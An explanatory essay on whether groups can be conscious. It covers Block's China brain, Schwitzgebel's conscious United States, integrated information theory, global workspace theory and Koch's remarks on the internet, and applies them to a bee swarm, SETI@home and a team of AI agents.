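Anthropic's agents could have finished their Lean proof just as quickly whether or not the team as a whole felt anything, so arguments about experience need a different starting point. One famous argument starts from an imaginary network that behaves exactly like a person.

### A nation in place of a brain

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a body that looks human but has no brain. Radio links connect its senses and muscles to the people of China, then about a billion. Satellites display a letter that shows which state the system is in, and each person follows one simple rule. For example, when the letter is G and a certain input arrives, one person sends a certain output and changes the letter to M. For an hour, these rules make the body respond to everything as a particular human being would.

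Block was mainly arguing against a version of functionalism that treats pain as a state defined by such a set of rules. The nation can be in that state, so if it feels nothing, pain must involve something more, and functionalism is wrong about experience. Block didn't claim to prove that the nation feels nothing. Serious doubt about whether it feels pain is enough to cast doubt on the theory, which implies that it does.

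Block admitted that intuitions can mislead, as they did when people felt sure that the Earth stood still, but he thought the intuition that the nation has no experiences had some rational basis. Human experience may depend on human psychology or the human nervous system, and the nation shares neither. If so, copying a person's responses is not enough to show that the nation has experiences.

One reply is that nobody can picture the network properly, so the feeling that it has no experiences is weak evidence. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put the number of people needed at 10^30,000,000 or more, roughly the number of on-off patterns that 100 million switches can form. But as *Four Challenges to Functionalism* points out, a scenario can be very unrealistic yet make sense, so functionalists still have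 to say whether the system would have a mind.

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, quotes Huebner's remark that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bones could be conscious as how a group could be.

The philosopher David Chalmers replies with a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with radio links to people who do the same jobs, and the finished system feels nothing. *Ep. 222*, a podcast episode on the debate by Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues, describes the difficulty of explaining what the person would experience halfway through. They would still call a tomato bright red. Either their experience has faded without their noticing, or it will vanish when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. Both are hard to believe, which suggests that the experience would survive.

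This reply helps only a network that copies a brain's organisation in detail. No real nation does that.

### Is the United States conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, makes a case for a network that already exists. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, without any immaterial soul. The argument runs as follows:

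1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence.
2. Aliens that behaved much like people would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have bodies made of separate pieces, or of smaller animals.
4. A group can therefore be conscious, even if it is not very clever.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually say make brains conscious, such as exchanging a lot of information, pursuing goals and monitoring itself.

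Two invented species support the third step. Supersquids have brains spread across a thousand tentacles, which they can detach to hunt while light signals keep the animal thinking as one. Antheads look like woolly mammoths, but ten million insects function as each one's brain. An anthead can enjoy Shakespeare even though none of its insects knows who he was. Schwitzgebel thanks Vernor Vinge, whose fictional Tines also think as groups.

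To compare the United States with a brain, Schwitzgebel starts with a brain's 10^11 neurons, each with about 1,000 connections, or 10^14 connections in all. The country has about 3 × 10^8 people, each with about 10^8 light-sensitive cells per eye. Much of what people see is the work of other people. If only 1/300 of this visual stimulation counts as communication, the total is

$$3\times10^{8}\times10^{8}\times\frac{1}{300}=10^{14}$$

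This figure is a high estimate of how much information people in the country exchange. It includes the visual stimulation people get from passing a wall that someone built in 1950, which tells them almost nothing new. Schwitzgebel also counts a million people watching online video, though viewers of the same film all receive the same signal and usually send nothing back to the people who made it.

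Schwitzgebel accepts that the quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, but argues that the information is also organised. In the United States, for example, the army goes around a mountain in its path, the census counts the population, and the State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs.

Several philosophers raised objections:

- Andy Clark has argued that human consciousness depends on very fast, synchronised activity in the brain. Schwitzgebel replies that a planet-sized alien might think with delays of hours, and it would be arbitrary to deny it experience for that reason.
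- Fred Dretske objected that the country's representations depend on the minds of other beings, as a thermometer's reading means something only to its users. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the country, whereas a thermometer's users are outside it.
- Daniel Dennett thought that calling the country conscious would mislead people, because its organisation is so unlike a human being's.
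- Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from the links between them.

Chalmers's suggestion is the hardest to dismiss. Schwitzgebel concedes that a mammoth steered by two intelligent creatures chatting in its hump might not be conscious as a whole, but replies that the United States has 300 million people who exchange far more information. That reply would be stronger with evidence about what the exchanges add. A country's response to an attack, for example, relies heavily on officials who can each understand the attack alone, whereas an anthead can understand Shakespeare even though none of its insects can.

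Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether the argument is a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a theory that rules this out, or a warning against general theories of consciousness.

### Rules against minds inside minds

A simpler way to exclude nations is to say that one conscious being can't be made of others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, adopted a rule of this kind for pain, partly so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as a single creature that feels pain.

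Block's counterexample to Putnam's rule involves people smaller than electrons who build spaceships that imitate the particles in ordinary matter. A traveller settles among them, and after a few years of eating and breathing, the traveller's body consists mostly of these ships, but the brain works as it always did. Block finds it implausible that the traveller would stop feeling pain because the ships have people inside them.

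Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers another rule against nesting. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the rule may not exclude real groups and seems ad hoc. The rule would also make a group's experience depend on details inside its members in a way that is hard to justify.

### Integrated information theory

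Integrated information theory also rules out one conscious system nested inside another, but derives this rule from a general account of consciousness. Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, developed the theory. Under it, a system is conscious only if its parts constrain one another. The measure of this, Φ (phi), is high when every way of cutting the system in two would remove strong influences between the two parts.

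List explains a simplified version. Divide a system into parts A and B, keep A's present state fixed, and set B's at random. The more uncertain this makes A's next state, the more A depends on B. Then do the same with the roles reversed:

$$\Phi = H(Y_A\mid X_A)+H(Y_B\mid X_B)$$

X stands for a part's present state, Y for its next state, and H for uncertainty in bits. The formula applies to the system's weakest cut, after allowing for the size of the parts.

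Suppose two lamps each copy the other's last state. If lamp B is set at random, lamp A is equally likely to be on or off next, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true of B, so Φ is 2. If each lamp copies only its own last state, Φ is 0. *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction* (Engel and Malone, 2017) explains that a digital camera with a million light sensors also scores 0, because each sensor responds only to its own part of the scene.

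*Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014) sets out some evidence for the theory. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing directly to experience. Its modules work largely independently, while areas of the cortex interact closely. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone who is awake, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. These findings fit the theory, but the pulse test doesn't measure Φ itself, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain.

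The theory's exclusion postulate matters most for groups. Under it, when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. Two people in conversation influence each other, so together they have some integrated information, but each brain has far more. The theory therefore implies two experiences, with no third one belonging to the pair. In a small simulated network described by Tononi and Koch, five clusters each have a Φ of 0.19 and the whole has 0.03, so the postulate excludes the whole network in favor of the clusters.

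The same postulate has an odd consequence if a group becomes highly integrated. Engel and Malone imagine an online democracy whose Φ slowly rises until it exceeds that of its citizens. At that moment every citizen would lose consciousness, although nothing in their brains had changed. Schwitzgebel makes the same point with an election in which one more postal vote could make all the voters unconscious.

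### List on what groups feel

List, who together with Pettit defended the view that groups can be agents, thinks a group can be aware of something without feeling anything. In his view, an investigating agency is aware of a fact if it holds the fact as an explicit belief and can use and report it. He even allows that a university sleeps during its vacation and wakes up if there is a scandal.

List thinks that a typical organisation has a low Φ because its departments depend more on their own members than on one another, the rest of a board could still act sensibly if some directors behaved at random, and most of the thinking happens inside people's heads. With so low a Φ, an organisation would have at most a tiny amount of experience, probably much less than a mouse. The exclusion postulate would rule out even that as long as the organisation's members were more integrated than the organisation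 itself.

List thinks this supports treating companies differently from people. An oil company can be responsible for a spill without having a person's right to free speech.

*What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group experience too quickly, since a group could in principle be integrated enough to have it. It adds that a group's experience would probably differ greatly from its members'. List allows that science-fiction groups could have a higher Φ, so the disagreement is mostly about what real organisations are like.

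Engel and Malone recorded who was speaking or typing from moment to moment in 68 groups of four and calculated a version of Φ from the pattern. Groups with higher scores did better on a range of tasks, with a correlation of 0.40 for groups talking in person and 0.35 for groups using text. But the recordings left out what people said and what their brains were doing, so they can't show whether the groups were more integrated than their members. The result is evidence about teamwork more than about experience.

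### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to the rest of the system. When a driver notices a red light, for instance, the same information can guide the foot on the brake, enter memory and come up in conversation.

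List points out that this theory would allow a group to be conscious if it had a workspace that gathered and redistributed information in the right way. But Chalmers objects that the theory doesn't explain why making information widely available should produce any experience. List suspects the theory explains awareness and assumes that experience comes with it.

The two theories probably disagree about Block's nation, though this is this report's inference. If the people copied a brain's workspace, global workspace theory would give no reason to deny that the nation was conscious. Under integrated information theory, the nation would not be conscious as long as each citizen's brain was more integrated than the network of radios.

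### Koch and the conscious internet

The best-known claims about a conscious internet come from the neuroscientist Christof Koch, Tononi's co-author. In Slate's *Could the Internet Ever “Wake Up”?* (2012), Koch estimated that the world's computers had about 10^18 transistors, a thousand times the number of connections in a human brain. He said that the internet could in principle be conscious and that it might already "feel like something" to be the internet. The Marginalian's *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable* (2012), a review of Koch's book, went further in its headline.

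Counting transistors is a poor argument by the standards of Koch's preferred theory, since the cerebellum has plenty of neurons but is thought to contribute little to consciousness. Dennett told Slate that the internet had suitable materials and connections, but that its very different architecture made consciousness "unlikely in the extreme". The physicist Sean Carroll noted that nothing like natural selection was pushing the internet toward consciousness. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, in *The net is evolving a structure not unlike the human brain*, wondered whether the internet might one day ask questions of its own, which is closer to a question about aims than about experience.

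Koch was more cautious in a later interview with WIRED. In an extract on downes.ca, he says that two people talking do not form a conscious "Übermind", because they interact far less than the cells within each brain do. Asked about the internet, he said it was "difficult to say right now". Carvalho (2014) quotes more of the answer, in which Koch says that the comparison with a brain depends on how integrated the internet is.

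Engel and Malone calculated their measure from records of when computers sent data over the internet, using samples of only 100 computers. The measure rose over six years, even though the sample size stayed the same. This may show that the computers' activity became more interdependent, but it doesn't show that the internet was more integrated than the computers in it.

In their 2014 paper, Tononi and Koch suspect that even a computer running a perfect simulation of a brain would break down into many tiny systems with low Φ, because each transistor connects to only a few others. In *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test*, the summary of a talk, Koch adds that conventional computers will not experience anything and that human-level consciousness would require hardware built more like a brain.

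By the time of Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*, an interview about Koch's latest book, the conscious internet had become one of several speculative ideas he had "toyed with". In Beshara Magazine's *Christof Koch* (2026), Koch says that no "uber-consciousness" unites the three people in the interview, and that a system's wiring, not its function, matters for consciousness.

Koch doesn't retract the 2012 remark in any of these statements, but his later position makes it hard to see how an internet of ordinary computers could be conscious, whatever its size.

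### Testing the theories

Supporters of both theories have agreed on predictions in advance and tested them together. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published results from 256 people who looked at images while researchers recorded their brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the cortex, which the researchers did not find. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Other results fitted one theory or the other. Koch told Beshara Magazine that researchers still disagree about whether the front or the back of the cortex matters most.

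Some scientists dispute whether integrated information theory is scientific. *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 paper called *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* The computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticized the theory by describing a system that would have an enormous Φ but do only mechanical arithmetic. List replies that the case against group experience still holds if a high Φ is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

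The brain experiments also don't test the exclusion postulate, because finding which areas of one person's cortex support experience can't show whether a group that includes that person has experiences too.

### A star network, a swarm and a team of AI agents

Applying the theories to real networks takes some guesswork, and the conclusions here are the author's inferences. SETI@home is the easiest case. Its home computers barely affected one another, so the network's Φ would be close to zero, as with the camera. It also had no global workspace, because the server collected the detections but didn't send them back to the home computers for use in their next workunits.

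A honeybee swarm is a stronger candidate under both theories. Its scouts recruit and silence one another, so its Φ would be above zero. But the neurons inside a bee affect one another much faster than bees in a swarm do, so each bee is probably more integrated than the swarm. In that case, the exclusion postulate implies that the swarm has no experience of its own.

A swarm is hard to call conscious under global workspace theory because a dance reaches only the few bees nearby, and most scouts never learn about the rival sites. The piping before take-off spreads much more widely, but it doesn't make the scouts' knowledge of the new nest available to the whole swarm.

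The verdict is most divided for the team of four AI agents that maintains a program. Under integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the hardware, and the team may not be a distinct piece of hardware, since the same chips can run several agents along with other customers' work. The team does not qualify as conscious on this theory because messages between agents add very little to the physical connections within the chips. The usual argument, that members are more integrated than their group, doesn't apply here because an agent running on ordinary chips has no experience as a whole either. Moving the same agents to brain-like hardware could change the verdict even if their output stayed the same.

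The team's shared file of notes looks more like a global workspace, since every agent can read it. A file that stores everything is closer to an archive, but the team could easily add a limit, so that agents competed to post one message at a time and all had to read the winning message. If that were enough for consciousness, programmers could make a conscious group in an afternoon. Supporters of global workspace theory who find this absurd could require the broadcast to be as fast as it is in a brain, but they would then have to explain why Schwitzgebel's slow, planet-sized alien feels nothing.
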